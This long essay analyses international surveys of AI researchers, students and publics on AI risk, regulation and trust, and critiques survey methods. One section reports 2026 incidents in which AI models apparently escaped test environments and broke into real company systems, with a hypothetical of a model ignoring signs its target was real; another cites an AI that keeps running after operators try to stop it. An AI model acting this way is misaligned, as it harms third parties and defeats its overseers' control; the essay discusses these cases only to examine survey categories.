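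English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish safety from security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a simple version of this distinction from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety means the system shouldn't harm its surroundings, and security means threats in its surroundings shouldn't harm the system.

Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, gives the example of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 as its focus moved towards national security and crime. A Chinese newspaper that used *anquan* for both words would have printed the same name before and after the change. Russian *bezopasnost* and German *Sicherheit* have the same double meaning.

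Zhao stresses that Chinese engineers know the difference between safety and security, but *anquan* can mean either, so they have to work out from the context which one somebody means. Even specialists can get this wrong. Suppose an attacker gets a false software update past a self-driving car's checks and changes how the car detects obstacles. The break-in is a security problem, and the crash it may cause is a safety problem. Reviewers who hear only of an *anquan* problem may check the list of possible accidents and never ask about attackers. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to use a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

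A survey respondent has less context than an engineer reading a technical report. If a pollster asks in Chinese how worried people are about "AI *anquan*", which can mean safety or security, one person may think of stolen data and another of a machine that won't obey. An English write-up that translates the term as "AI safety" will make some worries about hacking look like worries about misalignment, and one that uses "AI security" will do the reverse.

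Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the Chinese word *anquan*. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares American, European and Chinese policy documents, includes a table that lists 196 uses of *anquan* in the Chinese texts and translates it only as "safety". Readers who don't know Chinese can't tell from the table how many of those uses are about cybersecurity.

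This problem can't explain every result. The academics in the Aachen survey and the researchers in the London one answered in English, and the Aachen list named particular events, such as criminals misusing AI. Chinese students who were asked whether AI could threaten the human race didn't have to interpret *anquan* either. The double meaning causes the most trouble in broad questions about "AI safety" and in counts of how often the word appears in speeches or policy papers. Pollsters can avoid it by describing an event, such as an AI system that keeps running after its operators try to stop it.

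### When an AI system breaks into a company

Even in English, one event can fit several categories. In July and August 2026, several cases came to light in which advanced AI models broke through their intended boundaries and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's account of three incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and a report in *WIRED* that a leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped its test environment.

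Such events are hard to classify. Suppose testers tell an AI system that it is in a simulation but mistakenly leave it connected to the internet. The system ignores signs that its target is real and breaks into a company's computers.

A respondent who read about this could file it in at least four ways:

| What the respondent notices | Likely category |
|---|---|
| An intruder got into a company's computers | Cyberattack |
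| The system brushed aside signs that its target was real | Misalignment |
| The system acted outside the limits of the test | Loss of control |
| The testers left the system connected to the internet | Human error |

The same incident could accurately be called a cyberattack, a military threat and a case of misalignment. "Cyberattack" describes what happened to the victim, "misalignment" is a judgement about why the system did it, and "military" describes where people use the system, not what goes wrong with it. Ranking them on one list makes respondents choose between an effect, a cause and a setting. Mariami Tkeshelashvili avoids that choice in the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, where she calls the summer's events "cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control".

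The invented case also shows that a cyberattack isn't always misuse, though many surveys treat the two as nearly the same thing. The testers wanted to measure the system's hacking skills, not harm the company. If a criminal had given the system the same task, the break-in might have looked identical to the victim, but it would have been better called misuse.

Some experts may rank cybersecurity first because they fear losing control of AI. Respondents to the American survey pointed out that poor security could let adversaries manipulate AI systems or steal the files needed to run them. Experts who reason this way would be worried about both dangers and want to start by improving security.

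The main polls all closed before the summer's incidents became public. If the next survey in Moscow or Berlin finds more concern about cyberattacks, part of the increase may come from people who read about AI systems attacking a company without anyone intending it. The result would probably be reported as cyber threats further outranking misalignment, even though an unintended attack by an AI system is also a misalignment concern.

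### How much of the claim holds up?

Many practitioners outside the English-speaking world seem to worry more about what people do with AI than about AI with aims of its own. The German results support this directly, the London results support it if malicious use counts, and the Russian polls are consistent with it. "Misuse" describes this worry better than "cyber and military threats" because it also covers the fraud and disinformation that many respondents had in mind.

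The claim is much weaker for military threats. AI in warfare ranked high in Germany and first in the small Ukrainian exercise, but hardly anyone in the London survey mentioned international conflict unprompted as a worry. Almost nothing is known about Chinese practitioners' views on military AI, and engineers in China might be reluctant to discuss the subject with a pollster.

The contrast with English-speaking countries mostly disappears when the comparison includes people outside the safety community. AI Impacts' international sample was more concerned about misuse than misalignment, and the American security professionals put misuse first. Many engineers in California would agree with a German engineer who worries more about hackers than rogue AI, though a safety researcher there might not.

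That leaves open whether country has some effect of its own. To find out, a pollster would need to ask both AI researchers and security officials in, say, China and the United States about the same described events. If the Chinese researchers answered more like American researchers than like Chinese officials, profession would be the better explanation. If they answered more like Chinese officials, the common claim would finally have proper evidence. Nobody appears to have run such a poll, and the existing surveys can't replace it because they differ in country, profession and question all at once.

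## What regulation do they want, and do their own publics agree?

Most practitioners and students who answered questions about AI regulation want some regulation, but far fewer want governments to slow AI down. These answers come mainly from China, Russia and the international surveys, because the studies of developers in Africa, South Asia and Latin America mostly covered other subjects.

### What the Chinese students agreed to

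When Corvino and Li polled students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024, 85% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. In the same poll, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. If everyone answered both questions, at least 65% held both views.

Corvino and Li present this combination as unusual, since optimists in other countries tend to want less regulation. It may be less unusual than they suggest, because people can welcome a technology and still want it checked for safety. China had also been regulating AI since 2021, so students who agreed may have been content with the existing rules, while Americans who agreed were more likely to be asking for new ones. In the American polls that Corvino and Li cite, support ranged from 55% for a federal agency like the FDA to 82% for regulation in general.

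The finding that 61% of the students thought cooperation with the United States necessary means that 61% disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26% agreed. Students who expected AI to go wrong whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed, though there can't have been many of them in this group.

The statement also didn't specify what the two countries would cooperate on. In one American poll from late 2023, 59% supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare. In another from the same period, 71% disapproved of the chip company Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Someone could easily hold both opinions and not know how to answer a general question about cooperation.

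### Four things people call regulation

"Regulation" can mean at least four different things to a respondent. Suppose a company wants to release a new chatbot.

| Kind of regulation | What the government does | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Content control | Decides what AI may say | The chatbot must refuse to discuss a banned protest |
| Product safety | Requires tests, or makes companies pay for harm | The company must show that the chatbot gives correct doses of medicine |
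| Limits on development | Pauses or restricts work on more powerful systems | The company must wait before it trains a successor |
| State backing | Funds the industry and writes rules that help it grow | The company gets cheap computing power and clear rules on training data |

A government can do several of these at once. Corvino and Li note that China has a detailed set of AI rules and has given leading companies resources to compete with Western ones. Corvino and Li didn't ask the students which kind of regulation they had in mind, so the 85% could include people who wanted stricter censorship, better testing or more help for Chinese companies.

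Support varies widely when people are asked about specific measures. In the April 2023 poll of 566 people by Zeng Yi's team, 91% wanted a compulsory ethics and safety framework for every large model used in services to the public. Only 27% supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause in all research on large models, so at most a third wanted either kind of pause.

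The students' answers followed the same pattern a year later, with 35% supporting a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 43% opposing it. At least half of the students therefore wanted the government to regulate AI but didn't support a pause.

American adults were more likely than the students to support a pause. Corvino and Li cite 2023 polls in which between 51% and 61% supported one, depending on the pollster and wording. But this compares young people at elite universities with a whole population. AI researchers in general may have views closer to the students'. In University College London's 2024 survey, 29% agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and four in ten disagreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Some of those who disagreed may have wanted a pause, but others may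 just have wanted companies to take more care.

These polls are also old. More than half of AI researchers in the November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, so opinion may have shifted, but there is no equally recent poll of practitioners in China.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, includes an international poll by Google and the research firm Ipsos. The poll used "regulation" in yet another sense, as a way to protect industries that AI may affect. People had to choose between that and advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation. Overall, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. Support for regulation was highest in India, at 54%, and lowest in Nigeria, at 29%.

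The answers don't show that Indians are more worried than Nigerians about unsafe AI, because the question was about shielding industries from AI. An Indian who feared for the country's call centres could have chosen regulation without any concern about the technology's safety. The wording also made regulation sound like an alternative to medical progress. Outside the United States, Ipsos (2026) drew respondents from online panels and from "river" sampling, which recruits people while they browse. Both methods miss people who are rarely online, which matters more in Nigeria and India than in richer countries.

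### Russian scientists on bans and compulsion

Стрельцова and colleagues interviewed 30 leading Russian scientists in 2025. The scientists thought it pointless to ban AI from research or to make scientists use it. A sociologist from the Sverdlovsk region said that everyone has a laptop and nobody can track what they do on it. Others said enforcement would cost a lot and achieve little, new tools would let people get round a ban, and interference would slow down creative work.

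Most preferred to let scientists work out their own rules. A Moscow biologist expected curious colleagues to try every new tool and "sceptical conservatives", the biologist included, to try to restrain them until the two sides reached some kind of balance. All 30 had started using AI voluntarily, which Стрельцова and colleagues take as evidence that AI use can spread without compulsion.

The scientists' answers concern the use of AI in research, so they aren't evidence that they oppose rules for the most advanced models. A scientist who thinks nobody can police thousands of laptops may still believe a government can inspect a few large data centres. Scientists also have an interest in keeping officials out of their own work, and may feel differently about regulating technology companies.

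They did want some legal questions settled. An engineer said that the state would have to define AI before it could order anyone to use it or stop using it. A physicist didn't know which documents people were allowed to upload to an AI service and called this a "grey area". Scientists also wanted clearer rules on intellectual property, including the material that companies use to train AI. From the state, they also wanted longer-term funding, paid subscriptions, help accessing blocked foreign services, and AI courses for graduate students. Their answers to a poll question about whether the government should regulate AI would have depended on which of these matters came to mind.

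### Whom researchers trust

Researchers may want rules but distrust the people who would write them. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) asked 524 machine-learning authors how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public interest if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The survey's funders included Open Philanthropy and the US Department of Defense's Minerva Research Initiative.

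Scientific associations and international research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored above 2 for trust. The European Union averaged 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers had much less trust in national governments, and even less in the military of the country where they worked. Chinese technology companies scored below every American one on the list except Facebook.

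The low scores for Chinese companies mostly reflect the views of people outside China, because very few respondents worked there. Respondents who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those who studied in the United States did, and they rated the two groups of companies more similarly. A survey of researchers in Beijing might therefore have ranked the companies differently.

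The scores also don't show who researchers think should regulate AI. A scientific association can be honest and well-informed without the power to inspect a company. The survey's designers also meant "European Union" to include universities and other institutions in the EU, so some of its high score may reflect trust in European scientists rather than European law.

Researchers seemed rather unconcerned about relations between China and the United States. They rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage 13 problems carefully, and they rated reducing the risks of US–China competition lowest, at 1.77 out of 3. Those who had studied in China gave it 2.26, those who had studied in the United States 1.90, and those who had studied in Europe 1.59. The difference between the China and US groups was too small to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that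 some respondents may have thought the risk was real but doubted that governments and companies could manage it.

The same survey is one of the few sources of evidence on how researchers educated in China see military AI. Overall, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on weapons that select and kill people by themselves, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Those who had studied in China also objected most to the weapons and least to logistics, though many of them must have been working abroad. Nearly a third of all respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to build such weapons.

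Some of the support was for self-regulation by researchers. Fifty-nine percent agreed that research institutions should discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, which is fairly close to what the Russian scientists wanted.

### Who should answer for harm?

Two-thirds of the researchers in the University College London survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because inventors often blame users for what goes wrong. Almost all respondents also thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people.

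It is unclear whether "the people who create AI systems" meant companies or individual engineers. A researcher might agree in principle that creators are responsible but be much less happy about being sued personally. The British public distinguishes between companies and their engineers. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible for such incidents, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the researchers or engineers. Making companies legally liable for damage had 64% support, and letting the industry regulate itself had 24%.

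Researchers were at least as strict as the public about training data. Only a quarter of them would let companies train AI on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of researchers in industry and 37% of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of each group wanted explicit permission.

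Most researchers also thought that industry had too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open-source, which usually means that anyone can download and modify them. Open-sourcing models would take some power away from large companies, but it would also make limits on development harder to enforce, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A researcher who wants to hold companies to account can therefore favour a policy that many in the safety community consider dangerous.

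The University College London team reports that researchers and the public disagree about responsibility for the safe use of AI, among other subjects. The two groups agree more on whether there should be rules at all, as experts and the public did in Pew's 2024 American polls.

### Which governments do people trust?

In spring 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54%, according to Stanford HAI, but trust varied widely by country.

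| Country | Share who trust their own government to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Chile | 67% |
| India | 65% |
| Poland | 61% |
| South Africa | 55% |
| Germany | 49% |
| Brazil | 48% |
| France | 42% |
| Britain | 39% |
| Hungary | 33% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

These results don't include China or Russia. They also don't show a single Asian, European or Latin American attitude, since Japan is 49 points below Singapore and Hungary is 28 points below Poland.

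Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that 44% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos asked about regulating it responsibly, and the two firms recruit people differently. Even so, a 13-point gap between their results in the same country and year is a reason not to make much of small differences between countries.

Across the 25 countries in the Pew survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) adds that 55% trusted their own country. The machine-learning researchers polled in 2019 also trusted the European Union more than the American or Chinese government. Pew found that 60% distrusted China as a regulator and 48% distrusted the United States, which would make it harder to win public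 support for the cooperation the Chinese students wanted.

People who distrust their government may still want it to act. In a 2025 survey of the 50 US states, 41% thought federal regulation of AI wouldn't go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. In Britain, where trust is also low, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. People may prefer an independent regulator because they don't trust ministers.

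Support for product safety rules also seems widespread. Before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a poll in nine countries on whether independent experts should test powerful AI. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore, though Singaporeans are about twice as likely as Britons to trust their government to regulate AI.

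People can also fear their governments. *A Digital World*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, reports that 68% of internet users worldwide worried in 2021 about their own government using their personal data. The Chinese students also held both attitudes, since surveillance was their main AI worry.

### Do practitioners share the national mood?

Chinese practitioners might sound hopeful about AI, and German ones gloomy, because most people in their countries do. The broadest evidence on national attitudes comes from a poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries, which Gallup conducted in 2021, before ChatGPT, for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% of people worldwide said AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 28% said it would mostly harm them. In East Asia, the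 figures were 57% and 13%. In East Africa, 62% of Tanzanians and 57% of Kenyans and Ugandans expected mostly harm.

Russians were divided when the Public Opinion Foundation, a Russian pollster, asked 1,500 adults about the rapid spread of AI in April 2023. Of these, 33% saw bad consequences for humanity, 29% thought it was good, 14% thought it could be both, and 24% were undecided. The reasons people gave for concern were mental decline, unemployment, growing dependence on AI and technical failures that could cost lives, although the headline of Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023) makes it sound as if they feared extinction.

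The next table compares the views of practitioners or students with those of the public. The questions differ from row to row, and in the Chinese and Russian rows the two groups also answered different questions.

| Country of the public | Practitioners or students | General public |
|---|---|---|
| China | 80% of elite students expected more good than harm (2024) | 78% saw more benefits than drawbacks (2022) |
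| Britain | 9% of AI researchers worldwide said risks outweigh benefits (2024) | 28% said so (2023) |
| United States | 73% of AI experts expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs (2024) | 23% expected this (2024) |
| Germany | AI academics, mostly in Germany, gave an average value score of −4.0 (2023) | −19.7 (2023) |
| Russia | 62% of IT specialists had high trust in AI (2024) | 29% thought its spread was good for humanity (2023) |

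In Britain, the United States and Germany, people who work on AI were much more positive about it than the public. Only the Chinese row suggests similar attitudes, and it compares the public with students, most of whom weren't training to build AI. Researchers in Britain answered the University College London survey much like those elsewhere, so their views on the balance of risks and benefits seem closer to those of foreign colleagues than to those of the British public.

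Some of this optimism may have little to do with working on AI. In the Russian poll, 52% of people aged 18 to 30 thought the spread of AI was good, compared with 29% of all adults. In the worldwide poll, men were more hopeful than women (43% against 35% expected AI mostly to help), and people with internet access were more hopeful than those without (44% against 28%). Most AI researchers are men, many are young, and all have internet access. A fairer test would compare them with people of the same age, sex and education in other jobs.

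Internet access may also explain why the 2026 survey of young adults in Africa and South Asia found so much optimism. Most of its respondents used AI daily, while the worldwide poll included many people with no internet connection. Uganda's government has been enthusiastic about AI, though in 2021 most Ugandans expected AI to do mostly harm. It is unknown whether Uganda's AI developers agree with the government or the public.

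Practitioners and the public agree more about what could go wrong. British adults and the international researchers chose the same three main harms. Many Russians shared the Russian scientists' fear of mental decline, which the scientists described as a loss of critical thinking. Most of the disagreement is about the benefits. Among the British public, 36% didn't think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

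Researchers and the American public also disagree about which institutions to trust. In the 2019 survey, researchers working in the United States gave the American military a trust score of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 a year earlier. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did (1.74 versus 1.06). The public also thought managing competition with China was much more important than researchers did.

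The public in Singapore may have more faith in regulation than practitioners do. Most of the practitioners Hautala and Ahlqvist interviewed in Singapore and Finland doubted that regulation would work.

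## How much of the difference is produced by the surveys themselves?

Two groups of researchers with the same views can produce different survey results. The people who reply may not be typical of researchers in their country, or there may be too few of them. Changing a question's format can shift the answers more than any national difference found so far. In China and Russia, some respondents may keep their real opinions to themselves.

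### Who replies

In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues lost people at every stage.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Counted in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The team counted only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of those invited answered at least one question and 14% reached the last one. The gap between the two surveys' completion rates (14% against 5.3%) is therefore wider than the gap between their published response rates.

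Neither rate is unusual. Katja Grace's FAQ on the AI Impacts survey cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

A low response rate does harm only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A simple formula gives the size of the error:

true share = r ÷ (r + k × (1 − r))

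Here r is the share of respondents who are worried, and k is how many times as likely worried people were to reply as everyone else. If 40% of respondents are worried and k is 1.5, the true share is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1.5 × 0.6), or about 31%. For example, suppose 400 of 1,300 researchers are worried. If 15% of the worried and 10% of the others reply, the respondents are 60 worried researchers and 90 unworried ones, so 40% of them are worried. If worried people are instead two-thirds as likely to reply as the others, and 40% of respondents are worried, the true share is 50%.

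The formula doesn't include the overall response rate, so the error would be the same if 60% of the worried and 40% of the others had replied. A high response rate still helps, because it leaves fewer people whose opinions could differ from the respondents'. If 90% reply and 40% of them are worried, the true share must be between 36% and 46%. With a 4.3% response rate and the same 40% worried, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

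Non-response distorts comparisons between countries most when it biases their results in opposite directions. Suppose 40% of researchers are worried in each of two countries. In the first, worried people are 1.5 times as likely to reply as the rest, perhaps because they recognise the sponsor. In the second, they are two-thirds as likely, perhaps because they are wary of foreign questionnaires. The poll will show 50% worried in the first country and 31% in the second, a 19-point gap even though the true share is the same in both.

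The formula also shows which results non-response is unlikely to have changed much. In the London survey, 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the main worry. If people with that worry were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 2.3%, and if they were two-thirds as likely, it would be 5.0%. The true share would reach 10% only if they were less than a third as likely to reply. A difference that large seems implausible, so non-response probably doesn't explain why so few researchers named existential risk.

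In 2022 Grace, of AI Impacts, sent survey invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. It wasn't a careful experiment, but it counts against the idea that worried researchers replied because they recognised a safety organisation.

Women were about 66% as likely as the average researcher to take part in the 2023 survey, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Since about one in ten of those invited were women, their lower participation can't have changed the results much. Including more people who had studied in Asia would, if anything, have made researchers look more worried about extinction.

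Recruiting through networks causes a more obvious problem. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 forecasting tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers pointed this out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and one added that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore come from which experts agreed to take part and stayed to the end.

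### How small is too small?

Chance alone produces differences between small groups. For a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error on a percentage p is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). This is largest when p is 50%, the value used in the table. The margin on the gap between two groups of equal size is about 1.4 times as large, because both percentages are uncertain.

| People in each group | Margin for one group | Smallest gap that would stand out | A group of about this size |
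|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 31 points | Pashentsev's experts, from ten countries |
| 100 | ±10 points | 14 points | London survey respondents working in India |
| 300 | ±6 points | 8 points | London survey respondents working in China |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4 points | Corvino and Li's students |

A gap "stands out" here if two groups with the same opinions would show one that large by chance less than 5% of the time. This is a lenient test of what a survey can find, because if the true gap is exactly 14 points, two groups of 100 will show a gap that large only about half the time. The true gap has to be about 20 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a five-point gap as reliably takes nearly 1,600 people in each group.

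Margins of error are narrower for uncommon answers, so the London data are more useful than the table suggests. If 3% of respondents working in the United States named existential risk as their main worry, a share of 6% among those working in China would be a detectable difference, even with only about 300 of them.

Anyone who breaks down the results by country will also find some differences by chance. Testing all 51 of the London team's categories against the five characteristics it examined would take 255 comparisons, and about 13 would pass the usual 5% test even if no real differences existed. The team tested only selected combinations, and some of its results are much too strong to be due to chance. Searching dozens of countries for the one whose respondents worry most about deepfakes would be more likely to mislead.

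All these calculations assume random sampling. Corvino and Li's students were volunteers, so the ±3 points in the table does not account for any difference between these volunteers and other students.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

By far the largest effect comes from the lightning experiment in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues' 2023 report on the tournament. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing ten examples of known chances, including death by lightning, a coin landing tails (1 in 2), and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30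 million.

Asking for a percentage probably biases people towards numbers between 1 and 99. But the second format may have biased them just as strongly in the other direction, since the median answers were close to one of the examples. Probably few respondents had a considered reason to think extinction less likely than a particular baby becoming president.

The experiment also changed both the examples and the answer format at once. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader suggested testing them separately. One group would see the lightning and president examples written as percentages, and another would see only everyday examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five, before answering in the form "1 in X".

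A member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied, correctly, that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. If a change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 10,000, an estimate of 3% would become about 1 in 330,000.

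The median extinction estimate from Asian respondents to the AI Impacts survey was twice that of North American respondents. All respondents gave percentages, so the answer format can't easily explain the difference. But comparing a percentage poll from one country with a "1 in X" poll from another could show a gap thousands of times larger, even if respondents in the two countries agreed.

The choice of average can also make the same respondents look calm or alarmed. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its own earlier poll of the US public, in which the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%.

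Pollsters can also misdescribe the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave an expert panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain they will win. The institute corrected its wording that December.

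The same post complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If people disagree that much about what AI can do today, engineers in different countries may also disagree about how much progress the same scenario assumes.

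### Lists, and the people who sort the answers

When respondents choose from a list, the result depends on the options it includes. In the hh.ru poll, 79% of Russian IT specialists named fraud and data leaks as their main fear. In the London survey, where researchers answered in their own words, 0.9% mentioned fraud. Adding malicious use, privacy and security brings the London total to at most 17%. The Russian respondents may have had few options to choose from, whereas the London researchers could name anything, so the gap does not show that Russians worry nearly five times as much about these things.

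When a survey asks open questions, the results depend partly on how researchers sort the answers. In London, one researcher put a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 for the full set. The boundaries between categories aren't always clear. The team's sample answer for "misuse" is that AI could be misused "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Its category for lack of human oversight includes a complaint that algorithms will make important decisions with little human involvement, which another team might have called a worry about control. Moving the whole oversight category (1.9%) into "alignment and control" would raise the latter from 4.0% to as much as 5.9%.

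A survey in several languages adds translators to this process. If one team sorts the Chinese answers and another sorts the German ones, a difference in how the teams sort could easily look like a difference in what respondents fear.

### Guarded answers

Giving a stranger an honest answer may be dangerous under censorship or wartime laws against criticising the army. Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their opinions without identifying which people do.

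Suppose a pollster wants to know how many engineers at state-owned companies think AI could escape human control. The pollster randomly splits 1,000 engineers into two equal groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy my commute", and each engineer reports only how many are true. The average answer is 1.2. The second group sees the same three statements plus "AI could escape human control", and the average is 1.5. Because the groups were chosen at random, the extra 0.3 should come from the added statement, so about 30% of the engineers agree with it. If only 20% agree when asked directly, about 10% may be hiding their view.

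Researchers have used the method in both Russia and China, mostly to measure support for governments.

| What people were asked to support | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military action in Ukraine, 2022 | 71% | 61% |
| Xi Jinping's leadership, China, 2020 | About 94% | 65–70% |
| China's system of government, 2020 | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
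| Fidel Castro, Russia, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

The first row comes from an online sample of 3,000 Russians, which Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) describe in *Solid support or secret dissent?* The other items on their list were payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. They chose unpopular or disputed items so that few people would support everything on the list, which would reveal that they supported the war. In an earlier run, reported in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, the gap between direct answers and the list experiment came mainly from people who said they disliked taking risks. Of these, 66% supported the war when asked directly and 46% in the list experiment. The method made little difference among people more willing to take risks.

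The Chinese results come from *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, by Carter, Carter and Schick, who polled about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November. When asked directly, people overstated their support for the government by an average of 28.5 points. 8% said directly that fear of repression would keep them away from protests, but the estimate from the list experiment was nearly 40%. Carter and colleagues conclude that scholars should stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

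Other studies found smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, cite a national survey from 2012–13 that found a gap in political trust of only four points, and their own experiment found gaps of five to 14 points. Carter and colleagues object that the earlier survey did too little to hide people's individual answers. Its harmless items included facts that others could check, such as whether someone attended a sports match every week, and interviewers in face-to-face surveys have seen people count the items on their fingers.

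A more serious objection to the large estimates is that people seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which makes the added item look less popular than it is. In Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues' *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, the list experiment lowered measured support for Putin by 21 points, but it also lowered support for Fidel Castro by 14. Russians had no obvious reason to fear admitting that they disliked a dead Cuban leader. When the harmless items were statements instead of politicians, support fell by 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so undercounting could account for the whole drop for Putin.

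The ten-point gap in the Russian war study could also be mostly due to undercounting. Undercounting does not as easily explain the difference between cautious and bold respondents, since both groups had lists of the same length. Some Russians probably hid their opinion of the war, but the share is uncertain. The 28.5-point figure for China is uncertain for the same reason.

Nobody seems to have run a list experiment on AI risk in either country. It would be wrong to apply these studies' corrections to AI surveys, because saying that AI might go wrong is much safer than criticising Xi or the war. A list experiment on AI would also need a large sample. With about 1,600 respondents, Frye and colleagues could estimate Putin's support only to within about ten points either way, compared with about two for the direct question. Halving the ten-point margin would take four times as many respondents.

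No survey method can measure an opinion that people never formed because they lacked information. Almost 80% of Chinese citizens support the country's "social credit" schemes, which reward and punish people according to their trustworthiness. Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* describes research on how state control of the news helps create that support. Similarly, people who have read only favourable reports about AI may be sincere when they say it doesn't worry them.

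### Language, habits, sponsors and dates

Even factual questions can be more reliable for some groups than for others. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%. The agencies' results for the white majority didn't diverge like this. If surveys in one country can disagree that much about smoking, answers to an abstract question about the future of humanity could easily fail to be comparable between Moscow and Nairobi.

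A review of 44 papers on public surveys about AI found that 38 gave no sign that participants had offered feedback on the design. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. The median sample was 607 people, so size wasn't usually the main weakness. These surveys polled the public, but polls of practitioners face the same difficulty when their designers and respondents live in different countries. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk through their reasoning as they answered. That can reveal confusing questions, but only those that confuse people like the ones who took part in the test.

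A good translation can keep a question's meaning but change its strength. "Concerned" has near-equivalents in most languages, but some are closer to "interested" and others to "alarmed". Translation can also blur the difference between "safety" and "security", which several languages cover with one word.

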